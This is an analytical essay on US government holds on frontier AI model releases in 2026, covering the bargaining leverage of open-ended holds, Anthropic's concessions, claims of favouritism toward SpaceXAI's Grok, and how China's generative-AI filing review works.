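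Access to a frontier model for testing is like Monsanto's safety data, and a court would probably allow officials to ask for it from the maker of a powerful hacking tool. The "significant compute allocation" that Anthropic offered for government testing and research looks more like the raisins, at least where the research has nothing to do with the model under review. But Anthropic presented its commitments as voluntary, so it would be hard for the company to argue that officials took something from it. A developer that refused such a demand and stayed off the market would have a better case, because the Supreme Court has protected landowners who refused demands attached to building permits, though no court has extended that protection to export licences. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts when Lutnick's letter arrived, but it negotiated a settlement with the Commerce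 Department, so no judge has examined the terms.

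## How a hold on release becomes bargaining power

A lawsuit over a hold will probably outlast the hold, so a developer that wants its model on sale sooner has to bargain with the officials holding it back. How much it will give up depends mainly on what waiting costs. The most it would concede is about the delay it expects to avoid, priced at the profit it loses each day, plus any lasting losses to rivals:

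most worth conceding ≈ (expected days of delay if it refuses − expected days if it agrees) × profit lost per day + lasting losses avoided

The formula gives an upper limit, because the developer will try to concede less and officials may want nothing beyond a safe model. It also leaves out principle. In February Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for military use, knowing that it might lose its federal business, a choice that delayed profit doesn't explain.

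A developer loses less profit per day of a hold than a day's sales of the new model, because many customers keep paying for the old one. Withdrawing a model already on sale costs more per day, since customers have built products on it. Lutnick's order therefore probably gave officials more leverage over Anthropic than the request to wait gave them over OpenAI, even though the two holds differed by only six days.

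### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a hold costs a developer $10 million a day in profit, and officials will allow the model's release on day 10 if the developer agrees to their terms. Customers will wait 30 days. After that, some switch to a competitor for good, so each further day costs the developer another $5 million in future profit.

If the hold ends automatically on day 30, refusing delays release by 20 days, so the developer would concede at most $200 million. If the hold has no end date, the developer has to guess. If it sees a 50 per cent chance of release on day 30, a 30 per cent chance of day 60 and a 20 per cent chance of day 180, the average release date is day 69. On average, agreeing would then save 59 days of profit and avoid 39 days of delay after customers start to leave.

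| Kind of hold (illustrative) | Average days if the developer refuses | Profit saved by agreeing | Lasting losses avoided | Most worth conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends automatically on day 30 | 30 | $200m | 0 | $200m |
| Ends on day 10 or day 50, equally likely | 30 | $200m | $50m | $250m |
| No end date | 69 | $590m | $195m | $785m |

The middle row isolates the effect of uncertainty. The average wait is the same as in the first row, but a long hold drives customers away and a short one doesn't win extra customers to make up for it. In the last row, more than half of the 69 days come from the 180-day outcome, which the developer thinks unlikely. Officials can benefit from the developer's fear of a six-month delay without threatening one, as long as they avoid naming a date, as Lutnick did when he wrote "until further notice".

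The government's leverage shrinks every day under a hold that ends automatically, but it can grow under one with no end date. If the hold ends automatically after 30 days, a developer on day 25 would pay at most $50 million to skip the last five. If the hold has no end date, a developer still waiting after day 30 knows it isn't in the half released by then. It now expects to wait another 78 days at $15 million a day, so immediate release is worth almost $1.2 billion to it.

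Executive Order 14409 falls between these cases because it sets a 30-day limit but does not promise that a developer may safely release the model afterward.

If officials have the right to reimpose a hold, they keep their leverage after lifting it. By the same invented numbers, a new open-ended hold would cost the developer $885 million. If the developer thinks the yearly risk of one is 20 per cent when it annoys officials and 5 per cent when it cooperates, staying on good terms is worth about $130 million a year for as long as the right lasts. The right makes the first release worth slightly less, because officials can reverse it, but it also lets them keep asking for things long after that release.

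Lutnick kept such a right when he lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he promised no notice, hearing or appeal before using it. The law firm advises companies that buy AI services to ask vendors for a plan to move to another model, the right to terminate after a long suspension, and a statement that no export action is pending or threatened. Each of these is a concession by the developer, even if officials never use their right.

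The lasting losses may also be much larger than the example assumes. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their best models. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank thought the ban was bad news for American technology companies if it proved more than temporary. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a badly timed hold could cost them far more than some weeks of sales.

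### What weakens the government's hand

Delay also has drawbacks for the government, and a developer that knows this will doubt that a hold can last six months. If the developer in the example lowers its estimate of the chance of a 180-day hold from 20 to 5 per cent, and raises its estimate for release on day 30 by the same 15 points, the most it would concede falls from $785 million to about $450 million.

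The most obvious drawback for the administration is that a hold can hurt the United States in its competition with China. Trump had put off signing the May version of his order partly for that reason, and critics of the export controls used the same argument. O'Brien reported that Alex Stamos, the security expert who organised the open letter against the controls, told reporters that if the administration really wanted to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) described the message to foreign governments and companies as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." Losing foreign customers makes a developer more willing to settle, but it also sets back the administration's own aim of competing with China.

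Public criticism probably helped Anthropic too, though nobody outside the talks can tell how much. But people can only criticize a hold they know about. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He gave no names or dates, so it's unclear what rejection meant in practice. If he is right, officials have held back more models than the public record shows, and customers and outside experts had no chance to object.

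A developer can also withhold cooperation. Officials depend on companies to ask whether a model is covered, hand over a version close to the finished one, send engineers who can explain it, and report problems they find. A developer that expects punishment for reporting a weakness will be slower to report the next one, and the government would then learn about it from an attacker or not at all. Withholding cooperation is a weaker threat when one company does it alone, because its competitors may keep cooperating, and it does not remove the Commerce Department's power over exports.

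### When regulators use threats instead of rules

Lars Noah, a specialist in food and drug law, called this kind of pressure "arm-twisting" in *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997). An agency twists a company's arm when it threatens to impose a penalty or withhold a benefit to get "voluntary" agreement to something it couldn't order directly. Noah worried that this could let agencies escape the limits Congress had set for them, because companies that need an agency's goodwill rarely sue.

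In *Agency Threats* (2011), Tim Wu of Columbia Law School defended regulators' use of threats in industries where the technology is new and the facts keep changing. A regulator in that position may not know enough to write a good rule, and a mistaken rule is hard to undo. A warning letter or a private meeting lets it act on what it knows and change course later. Wu thought informal methods were much harder to justify in a mature industry.

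Frontier AI in 2026 meets Wu's condition about as well as any industry could. Officials didn't know how much a jailbreak of Fable 5 mattered, and a regulation written in June would have been out of date by autumn. But his argument only covers threats about what officials are unsure of. Uncertainty about a model's hacking skill is a reason to ask for a pause or another week of tests, but not for money, shares or political favours, which is where Noah's worry is most serious.

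### A test for unrelated concessions

In most cases, officials are demanding an unrelated concession if they would still want it after learning that the model was harmless. A share of the company, a dropped lawsuit or a cheaper contract would be worth as much to them as before, but a new filter against a particular jailbreak would be worthless.

Some conditions give a mixed answer. Early access lets testers check a model, but it also gives the NSA a first look at a tool for its own operations. Three further questions help with these:

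- Does the condition reduce the risk that officials named when they imposed the hold, and not one they named later?
- Would they ask the same of another developer whose model posed the same risk?
- Does the obligation end when the risk does?

A concession can fail all of these tests even if no abuse occurred, because companies offer governments things all the time. So it also matters whether officials used a hold, or the threat of one, to get the concession. A message that mentions both the hold and the concession would be good evidence that they did. Timing is much weaker evidence, since a company negotiating a release is usually discussing several other things with the same people.

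### Anthropic's commitments in June

The official account is that Anthropic had a security problem, fixed it and agreed to behave better. Before the controls ended, an official described two conditions for lifting them in a Washington Post story, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*. Anthropic had to account for everyone who had received Mythos and strengthen Fable 5 against jailbreaks. Officials said the company had taken days to identify about 50 recipients it had added to an approved list. Someone close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld any partner's name.

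Both conditions easily pass the test, because each addresses a risk officials had named and ends once the company has met it. The promises Anthropic published on 30 June went further.

| Promise | Would it reduce the risks officials named in June? | Would officials want it if the model were harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| A better filter against Amazon's technique | Yes | No |
| Prompt reports of serious jailbreaks | Yes | No |
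| Early access to future models and their safeguards | Yes, for later models | Partly, as a first look at new tools |
| Reports on malicious users before publication | Somewhat | Yes, as intelligence |
| Joining the government's clearinghouse for software flaws | Very little | Yes |
| Computing power for government testing and research | Testing, yes; research, only if it concerns these risks | Yes |
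| Dedicated teams for "shared government priorities" | Depends on the priorities | Yes |

The last two rows are the most doubtful, because Anthropic did not give an amount of computing power, a list of priorities or an end date. Spencer Fane argues that orders backed by criminal penalties had made the voluntary scheme "coercive in practice", and says the exact terms remain undisclosed.

Several facts count against this view. Anthropic said its list combined existing work with new proposals of its own. It had been warning about its models' hacking skills since April, so it had its own reasons to help government testers. It also asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers, so its competitors would share the burden.

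In the published terms, Anthropic did not promise to drop its lawsuits against the Pentagon or relax its limits on military use, the clearest unrelated concessions it could have made. If officials asked for either in June, they didn't get it. Anthropic won in a California court in August and was still litigating in Washington in the autumn. On the public evidence, it mostly agreed to safety conditions under heavy pressure, and to some open-ended help that a developer with more time might have limited.

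### The October remark about export controls

At the time, the administration denied any wider motive for the June order. David Sacks wrote that people who tied it to the Pentagon dispute were "wrong" and that the matter "should be easily resolved", according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. In October a White House official gave a different explanation, describing export controls as a lever and saying they had followed a refusal of "unfettered access", according to Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

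To critics this sounds like an admission that officials punish developers for declining a voluntary scheme. How bad it is depends on who wanted access and for what. If government testers wanted to examine the models without safeguards, the demand passes the test, because they can't measure a model's hacking skill any other way. If the military or the spy agencies wanted to use the models without restrictions, the demand fails, and Sacks was wrong about the Pentagon dispute. The phrase resembles the Pentagon's demand in February for "all lawful uses" of Claude. But the government had reportedly helped test Fable 5 before its launch, so a flat refusal of testing is hard to believe. Anthropic may still have limited what the testers could do.

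The remark was at least the fifth explanation given for the order, after foreign military intelligence, an unfixed jailbreak, the list of Mythos recipients and a suspected China-linked group. Several of these can be true at once. One official's account, given four months after the event, is not enough to show that a refusal of access was the real cause, but it does show that at least one person in the White House regarded export controls as a bargaining tool.

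Whatever the motive was in June, a threat works if developers believe it. In the same week, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, that Thursday. A developer wondering what the penalty might be would naturally think of June. Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic, is in charge of designing the system through which companies will report hacks and jailbreaks.

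### Public stakes in AI companies

Trump's idea that the public might own part of the leading AI companies fails the test more clearly than anything else on the record. A government shareholding would not make any model harder to misuse, and it would be worth having even if the models were harmless. This does not show whether officials ever connected the idea to a release.

The idea of government stakes in AI companies had several sources. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a paper in April, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In early June Senator Bernie Sanders called for a one-time 50 per cent tax on the top AI companies, payable in stock. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that stakes of 1 to 5 per cent had come up as a milder alternative, and that Trump said "We'll look into that." When TIME later asked him whether the government might invest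 in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Supporters say ordinary Americans should share in the wealth AI creates. Critics worry about how ownership would affect regulation. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, warned in the NOTUS article that a government with shares might become less willing to enforce safety rules. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". The administration is also divided. BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reported that when Michael was asked in September whether the administration should take such stakes, he said "I hope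 not".

The timing of OpenAI's talks about a government stake looks awkward. On 2 July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the talks were very preliminary and noted that a stake would give officials a vested interest in decisions about limiting OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 was then in limited preview, and officials reportedly cleared it five days later. But OpenAI had published its wealth-fund idea about two months before the hold, and it wanted other developers to give up similar stakes. Anthropic's models came back on 1 July, and a source told Reuters that month that Anthropic had never discussed government ownership. These facts suggest that a stake was not a condition of release.

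The sums don't fit a simple trade either. OpenAI had reportedly discussed a stake of 5 per cent. At the $1.4 trillion valuation it later sought, that stake would be worth $70 billion, or about 19 years of lost profit at the invented rate of $10 million a day. Avoiding a hold of two or three weeks could not be worth that much. A developer that gave away shares on that scale would more likely be seeking years of goodwill, or public support for the industry.

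The government has obtained shares from companies under pressure from Trump before. In August 2025 he called on Intel's chief executive to resign over past ties to China, and days later announced that the government would take about 10 per cent of the company. The government also took a "golden share", which carries special veto rights, in U.S. Steel when Trump let Nippon Steel buy the company after a national security review. The U.S. Steel case is the closer precedent, because officials could block the deal and obtained a lasting say in a private company before it went ahead. There is no public evidence that officials have attempted the same with an AI release.

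### The request to pause cryptography research

The December request concerned research rather than a finished product. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

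The request passes the test. It addresses a specific danger, and officials would have no reason to make it if the models were bad at mathematics. The NSA has a second interest, because it breaks codes and gains from being among the few who know of a weakness. But it also told everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that is designed to withstand quantum computers and doesn't share the weaknesses the companies found. It would have kept quiet if it mainly wanted to exploit those weaknesses.

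Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) did not announce a pause. The companies wrote that they test their models' cryptographic skill to give defenders time to act, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. In *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), AFP took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. The statement fits either continued work or a quiet pause by some teams.

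The companies did concede a lot to the government. They consulted officials on what to disclose and when, restricted access to their findings, and kept their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret. They also promised safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used encryption. These measures all reduce the danger that worried officials.

Officials responded publicly with praise and a reminder of the companies' promises. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, who called it "critical" that the companies act responsibly, as they had promised in the White House Accord. Clayton mentioned no penalty. The companies signed the accord voluntarily in September, and Trump has called it "morally binding".

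The bargaining model offers one explanation for why the companies could decline to announce a pause. No known release was waiting on their answer, so officials could not offer to shorten a delay in return. The government also needed the companies to keep reporting what their models found, and punishing them for the first report would have made that less likely. This explanation is uncertain because one of VandeHei's unnamed models may have belonged to one of these companies and been under review at the time. If so, that company's decision about the research would have been much harder than the public statements suggest.

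## Developers with and without ties to the government

A developer's ties to the government may affect how quickly it can settle a hold, and perhaps whether officials impose one at all. A contract gives the developer allies inside an agency and gives the agency a payment to withhold. Security clearances and classified facilities let a developer's staff see the secret parts of a review. Other ties are government ownership, through shares or special voting rights; personal access, meaning the ability to get a cabinet secretary or the president on the phone; and political closeness, through donations, public support and agreement on policy.

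A company can have some of these ties and lack the others. Anthropic's usefulness to the government did not protect it from government action. It had models on the Pentagon's classified networks before its competitors did, and the NSA was testing Mythos when the June export order cut off the agency's access along with everyone else's, according to Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s government chaperone*.

### The American developers compared

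In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. By the spring of 2026 the four companies' relationships with the government differed greatly. As far as is publicly known, the government owns no part of any developer in the table, though OpenAI has discussed giving it a stake.

| Developer | Government work | Access and politics | Review in 2026 |
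|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pentagon contract; a deal for classified networks; a former NSA director on its board | Altman talks to cabinet members directly; the company's president and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump fund | GPT-5.6 held for 13 days; Astra reviewed |
| Anthropic | Pentagon contract, then exclusion as a supply-chain risk | Open conflict with the White House; gave $20 million to a group that backs AI regulation | Fable 5 withdrawn for 19 days, Mythos 5 for at least 14 |
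| Google | Pentagon contract; classified cloud services | Its subsidiary YouTube paid $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump | Testing agreement; no known hold |
| Microsoft | Decades of defence work; classified cloud services | Gave to Trump's inauguration, like most of its competitors | Testing agreement; no known hold |
| Meta | Lets the military use its Llama models | Zuckerberg lobbied against the May order; Meta paid $25 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump | Officials pressed it to sign a testing agreement |
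| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Pentagon contract; a deal for classified networks; its parent launches military satellites | Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election and worked in the White House until May 2025 | Testing agreement; no known hold |

Anthropic, the developer with the worst relations, got the harshest treatment, as a critic would expect. The rest of the table fits a political explanation less well. OpenAI had given the administration a good deal, but officials still held its model back. Google and Microsoft are less close to Trump than Musk is, and they have had no known hold either, though neither had yet released a general-purpose model that people compared with Mythos. In July, Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini reports.

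Meta is an even better test of whether the government leaves friendly developers alone. In May, Zuckerberg and Musk both lobbied against the executive order, and Trump pulled it. A month later, officials emailed Meta to ask for its models. Reuters, relaying a New York Times report based on four people familiar with the request, described Meta as the only major American developer that had not agreed to share its models. A Meta spokesperson said the company hoped to sign an agreement soon, and the Commerce Department confirmed to Quartz (2026) that CAISI approaches companies about voluntary agreements. By 4 August, Meta had staff at the White House briefing on the framework. Zuckerberg's access may have helped delay the rules for all developers, but officials still asked Meta for its models.

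Anthropic also drew attention through its own warnings. According to O'Brien, David Sacks said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April, described Mythos as something like a cyber weapon and "spiked the cortisol level". Sacks meant this as a criticism, but he conceded that there was some truth in the warning. The developer that alarmed officials most was also the one they disliked most, so Anthropic's case alone can't separate the effects of alarm and dislike.

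### Grok 4.5 and the charge of favouritism

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business is now called SpaceXAI. On 28 June Musk announced that SpaceXAI's next model, Grok 4.5, was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026). OpenAI had just begun its preview of GPT-5.6. Grok 4.5 went on sale on 8 July, a day before GPT-5.6, and neither SpaceXAI nor the government announced any review. It launched without a model card, SpaceXAI's equivalent of a system card, which Park (2026) criticized in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. SpaceXAI published a card on 14 July that does not mention government testers.

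It looks bad that a developer whose owner had paid for much of Trump's campaign sold Grok 4.5 freely while a competitor waited. Whether this was favouritism depends largely on how dangerous the model was.

Strictly, it could not have met the threshold for a covered frontier model, because the agencies had until 1 August to build the benchmark and set the threshold. In early July officials were relying on judgment, and Axios' source described GPT-5.6 as "Mythos-like". The closest public equivalent to a common measure is CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws.

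| Model | CyberGym score (%) | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, updated version | 85.6 | Released on 22 June, no reported hold |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8 | Withdrawn on 12 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | Limited preview from 26 June to 9 July |
| Grok 4.5 | 80.4 | On sale from 8 July |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1 | On sale throughout |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | On sale throughout |

The first figure comes from Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). The others come from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), which took competitors' scores from their own system cards. Grok 4.5 scored between a model that officials restricted and one they left alone, slightly closer to the second.

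I would not lean on a gap of two or three points, though.

In August, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) listed Grok 4.5 at 79.0 and GPT-5.5 at 81.8. A month earlier, the company had listed GPT-5.5 eight points lower. The card doesn't explain the change, which probably reflects a version or set-up with fewer refusals. The change is larger than the gap between Grok 4.5 and Mythos 5. High scores on a test like this also bunch together near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing attacks, although many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare them barely showed it. ExploitBench does show a clear difference between those two models, but it has no public score for Grok 4.5.

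Musk's claims are more useful here than the scores, because he has a strong incentive to exaggerate. He called Grok 4.5 "Opus-class", and Axios noted that the company did not claim to beat its competitors' largest and latest models. In September he said that SpaceX might have a model at the level of Fable or GPT-6 in two to three months, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* (2026). So by his account, Grok 4.5 was about as capable as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was selling at the time without interference.

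The best evidence for favouritism is GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of OpenAI's family, which was delayed with the others although OpenAI rated it only about equal to GPT-5.5. SpaceXAI's two cards show Grok 4.5 slightly ahead of Terra at answering questions about code and at banking tasks, and slightly behind at office work. If officials insisted on holding Terra and never asked about Grok 4.5, they treated two similar models differently. But OpenAI may have kept the family together for its own convenience, and nobody has said publicly whether the decision to hold Terra was OpenAI's or the officials'.

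CAISI's agreement with xAI, signed in May, covered testing before release but did not oblige the company to do anything. Herald Business, citing the New York Times, reported in June that xAI and four other developers had already submitted their latest models. For xAI that was probably an older Grok, since Musk wrote on 28 June that training was still improving Grok 4.5. Testers could have examined Grok 4.5 in the ten days before launch, or not at all. According to the August card, SpaceXAI gave an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 to outside evaluators, who corroborated the company's results on hacking. The card doesn't name the evaluators. These sources don't show whether the government reviewed either model before release.

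The public facts are consistent with officials letting Grok 4.5 through because it was less dangerous or because it was Musk's. Invented numbers show why the launch is weak evidence for either explanation. Suppose officials who cared only about risk would have let such a model through 80 per cent of the time, and officials who favoured Musk 95 per cent of the time. A reader who had thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the probability of favouritism at about 54 per cent. How officials treated a Grok that clearly matched Mythos would be far more informative. If officials who cared only about risk would let it launch without a hold 10 per cent of the time, and officials who favoured Musk 80 per cent of the time, a launch without a hold would take the same reader from even odds to 89 per cent. Musk forecast in September that a Grok matching Mythos would arrive between late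 November and late December 2026.

The release of Grok 4.6 on 12 August gives the critics a somewhat stronger case. According to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), the model scored essentially even with GPT-5.6 Sol on a widely watched index of general ability. The framework, with its "state of the art" test, was in force by then, and SpaceXAI launched the model eight days after officials briefed the companies, again with no announced review. However, Grok 4.6 still trailed Sol on CyberGym, 79.7 to 83.6, and it is not publicly known how officials interpret "state of the art".

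Test results and government records could settle the matter faster than another launch. CAISI could run Grok 4.5 and Terra through the same hacking tests with the same token budget, and officials could release the dates on which they got access to each model. They could also release any message asking SpaceXAI to wait, or any record of a decision not to send one.

The evidence that officials were harsh on Anthropic is stronger than the evidence that they were lenient with Musk. Ten days after Lutnick barred foreigners from using Anthropic's models, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym. At the same time, OpenAI expanded its partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the EU. Neither the White House nor OpenAI answered Axios' questions about the difference in treatment. There may be a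 legitimate explanation, since OpenAI aimed the model at security companies and researchers, and nobody had reported a jailbreak. But Lutnick's letter also covered Mythos 5, which was likewise available only to vetted users. The White House had also removed a CAISI director who had worked at Anthropic.

Two other facts are weaker evidence than they seem. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) describes how Washington largely stood aside in February while French authorities searched the offices of Musk's X over illegal content, including images made with Grok. The administration objects to European rules on online content whichever American company they affect, so this reveals little about how it treats Musk in particular. Sacks defended the order against Anthropic in mid-June, but two weeks later he warned that restricting access to American models would endanger Trump's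 AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). By then the White House had asked OpenAI to wait. Sacks may have been more lenient towards OpenAI, or he may have accepted one recall but opposed making recalls routine. He had also left his White House job.

### What a review costs a small or foreign developer

The six companies in the table can all handle a review. They have Washington offices and lawyers, and most have staff with security clearances. A start-up with a model capable enough to qualify for review would have to acquire all of these at once.

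Clearances are the slowest part. A company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for a facility clearance, and officials check for foreign ownership or control before granting one. Clearances for individuals normally go only to American citizens, and a top-secret investigation often takes more than half a year. Without cleared people, a developer can learn that its model is above the secret threshold but not which tasks put it there. It then has no way to argue that the testers made a mistake or to fix the specific ability that worried them.

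Much of the cost of a review is also fixed, such as keeping experts in Washington, as OpenAI did during its preview. If a review took $2 million of engineers' and lawyers' time, that would be 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 4 per cent for one with sales of $50 million.

The delay may hurt a developer more than the cost of the review. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 at intervals of about five and six weeks, a common pace for a developer trying to catch up. A full 30-day window before each release would take up most of that time, unless the developer submitted an early version during training. Waiting is harder for a company with one product and perhaps a year of money in the bank than for a company that can keep selling its existing products in the meantime.

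For now this is mostly a worry about the future, because few small companies build models that the framework would cover. The more immediate complaint is about who attended the discussion of the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only a handful of companies did. Smaller developers already feared entrenchment, a concern that advocacy groups later raised in their letter to Trump.

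Foreign developers have the same problem, but worse. Most of their engineers can't get American clearances, and the NSA is unlikely to share classified results with a French or Canadian company. Politico's sources described the scheme as aimed at American products, so Mistral in Paris or Cohere in Toronto may never be asked to take part. They would then avoid the delay, but if American hospitals or agencies came to expect reviewed models, they would have none to offer and no obvious way to get one reviewed.

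### Open-weight developers and Kimi K3

Officials exempted makers of open-weight models from the review. Nolan found some people arguing that this helps those companies, because they can launch a model on the day they finish it while a closed competitor waits up to a month. Others argued that it hurts them, because customers may come to prefer closed models that they think of as "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights also told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to.

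The first effect seems stronger at present. Neither side has to publish a review, so customers have no seal of approval to look for, but the review does delay release. The June recall also made open-weight models more attractive as a backup. If officials started to publish a list of reviewed models, the balance could change quickly, and open-weight developers would want a way to volunteer for review.

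The American government has no practical way to delay a Chinese developer's release. The Commerce Department can ban foreign software from the American market, as it did in 2024 with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, and several agencies and states barred DeepSeek's app from government devices in 2025. Such bans can stop a company from selling a hosted service but do little about a model file that people have already downloaded. So American testers see a Chinese model when everyone else does. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model came out, and CAISI and UK AISI published preliminary results on Kimi K3 within six days of its release.

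Critics of the holds cite Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled on 17 July. CNBC, in a report carried by ChinaTechNews, said it had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks called it "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." SpaceXAI's August card collects results from outside testers that allow a rough check.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 |
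|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1, long software tasks (%) | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 54.0 |
| SWE-Marathon v1.1, very long software tasks (%) | 48.1 | 45.0 | 42.5 | 29.4 |
| APEX-SWE, integration and fault-finding (%) | 48.0 | 58.8 | 45.8 | 53.6 |
| APEX-Agents, banking, consulting and legal work (%) | 55.4 | 59.2 | 56.7 | 47.1 |

CNBC's description is reasonably accurate for this kind of work. Kimi K3 beat Sol on two of the four tests and Fable 5 on one. Grok 4.5, which supposedly escaped review, lost on three of the four to Kimi K3, a Chinese model released nine days later. None of the four tests measures hacking.

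The holds shortened the time that American companies had the market to themselves before Moonshot's Kimi K3 arrived. Fable 5 was on sale for 19 days before then, instead of the 38 it would have had without the recall, and GPT-5.6 had eight days of general sale instead of 21. The holds did not help Moonshot build Kimi K3, since training a model of this size takes months and both holds were over before it appeared. Sacks's argument is strongest when it rests on the lost time on the market, and it gets stronger as the gap between American and Chinese models shrinks, because a fixed delay of two or three weeks takes up a larger part of a shorter lead.

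In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. If such copying helps Chinese developers catch up, limiting a new model to a few known customers slows the copying for as long as the preview lasts. But a delay of two or three weeks is a small benefit, and it was not the reason officials gave. The American lead also matters less to defenders than to shareholders. A bank trying to patch its systems wants the best model early, whichever country's company sells it.

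### How China reviews AI services

Moonshot faces a compulsory review in China that has a published standard but mostly covers other matters. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require companies to file any service for the Chinese public that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes nearly every public chatbot. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. The process is roughly as follows.

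1. The company assesses its own model or hires an outside firm to do it. A technical standard of February 2024, which officials have since turned into a national one, sets the pass marks. Staff check at least 4,000 random items of training data by hand, and 96 per cent must be acceptable. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and the model must answer at least 90 per cent of a sample acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer.
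2. It files the assessment with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with its user terms, its rules for the people who label data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the papers and put their own questions to the model, then pass the case to the national regulator in Beijing for a further review.
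4. If Beijing agrees, the regulator gives the service a filing number and publishes its name, and the company displays the number in its product.
5. After a major update the company assesses the model again itself. A business that merely connects its app to a model already on the list registers with the province, which is quicker.

The measures set no overall deadline, and companies usually expect the review to take several months. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, so the staff asked other companies what to change and passed on the second attempt, months later. The first group of models, which included Baidu's chatbot, opened to the public 16 days after the measures took effect, presumably because regulators had already been examining them. The regulator counted 302 filed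 services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. It does not publish how many it rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

Political risks come first among the 31 in China's review, starting with content that offends "core socialist values" or calls for overthrowing the state. The pass marks depend little on whether a model can break into a browser, so a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos could pass. Because the filing applies to a service offered in China, a developer can apparently post the weights abroad without a separate approval. A Chinese start-up, unlike an American one, knows the pass marks in advance and can look up which competitors have passed. It also doesn't need to be state-owned, since the first group to pass included private start-ups along with Baidu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

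### Apple's AI features in China

On paper the measures treat foreign and domestic companies alike, although the regulator can have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not on the list, at least partly because their makers don't offer them in China. In November 2024 a senior Chinese official told the Financial Times that foreign companies faced a long and difficult process unless they worked with a local partner.

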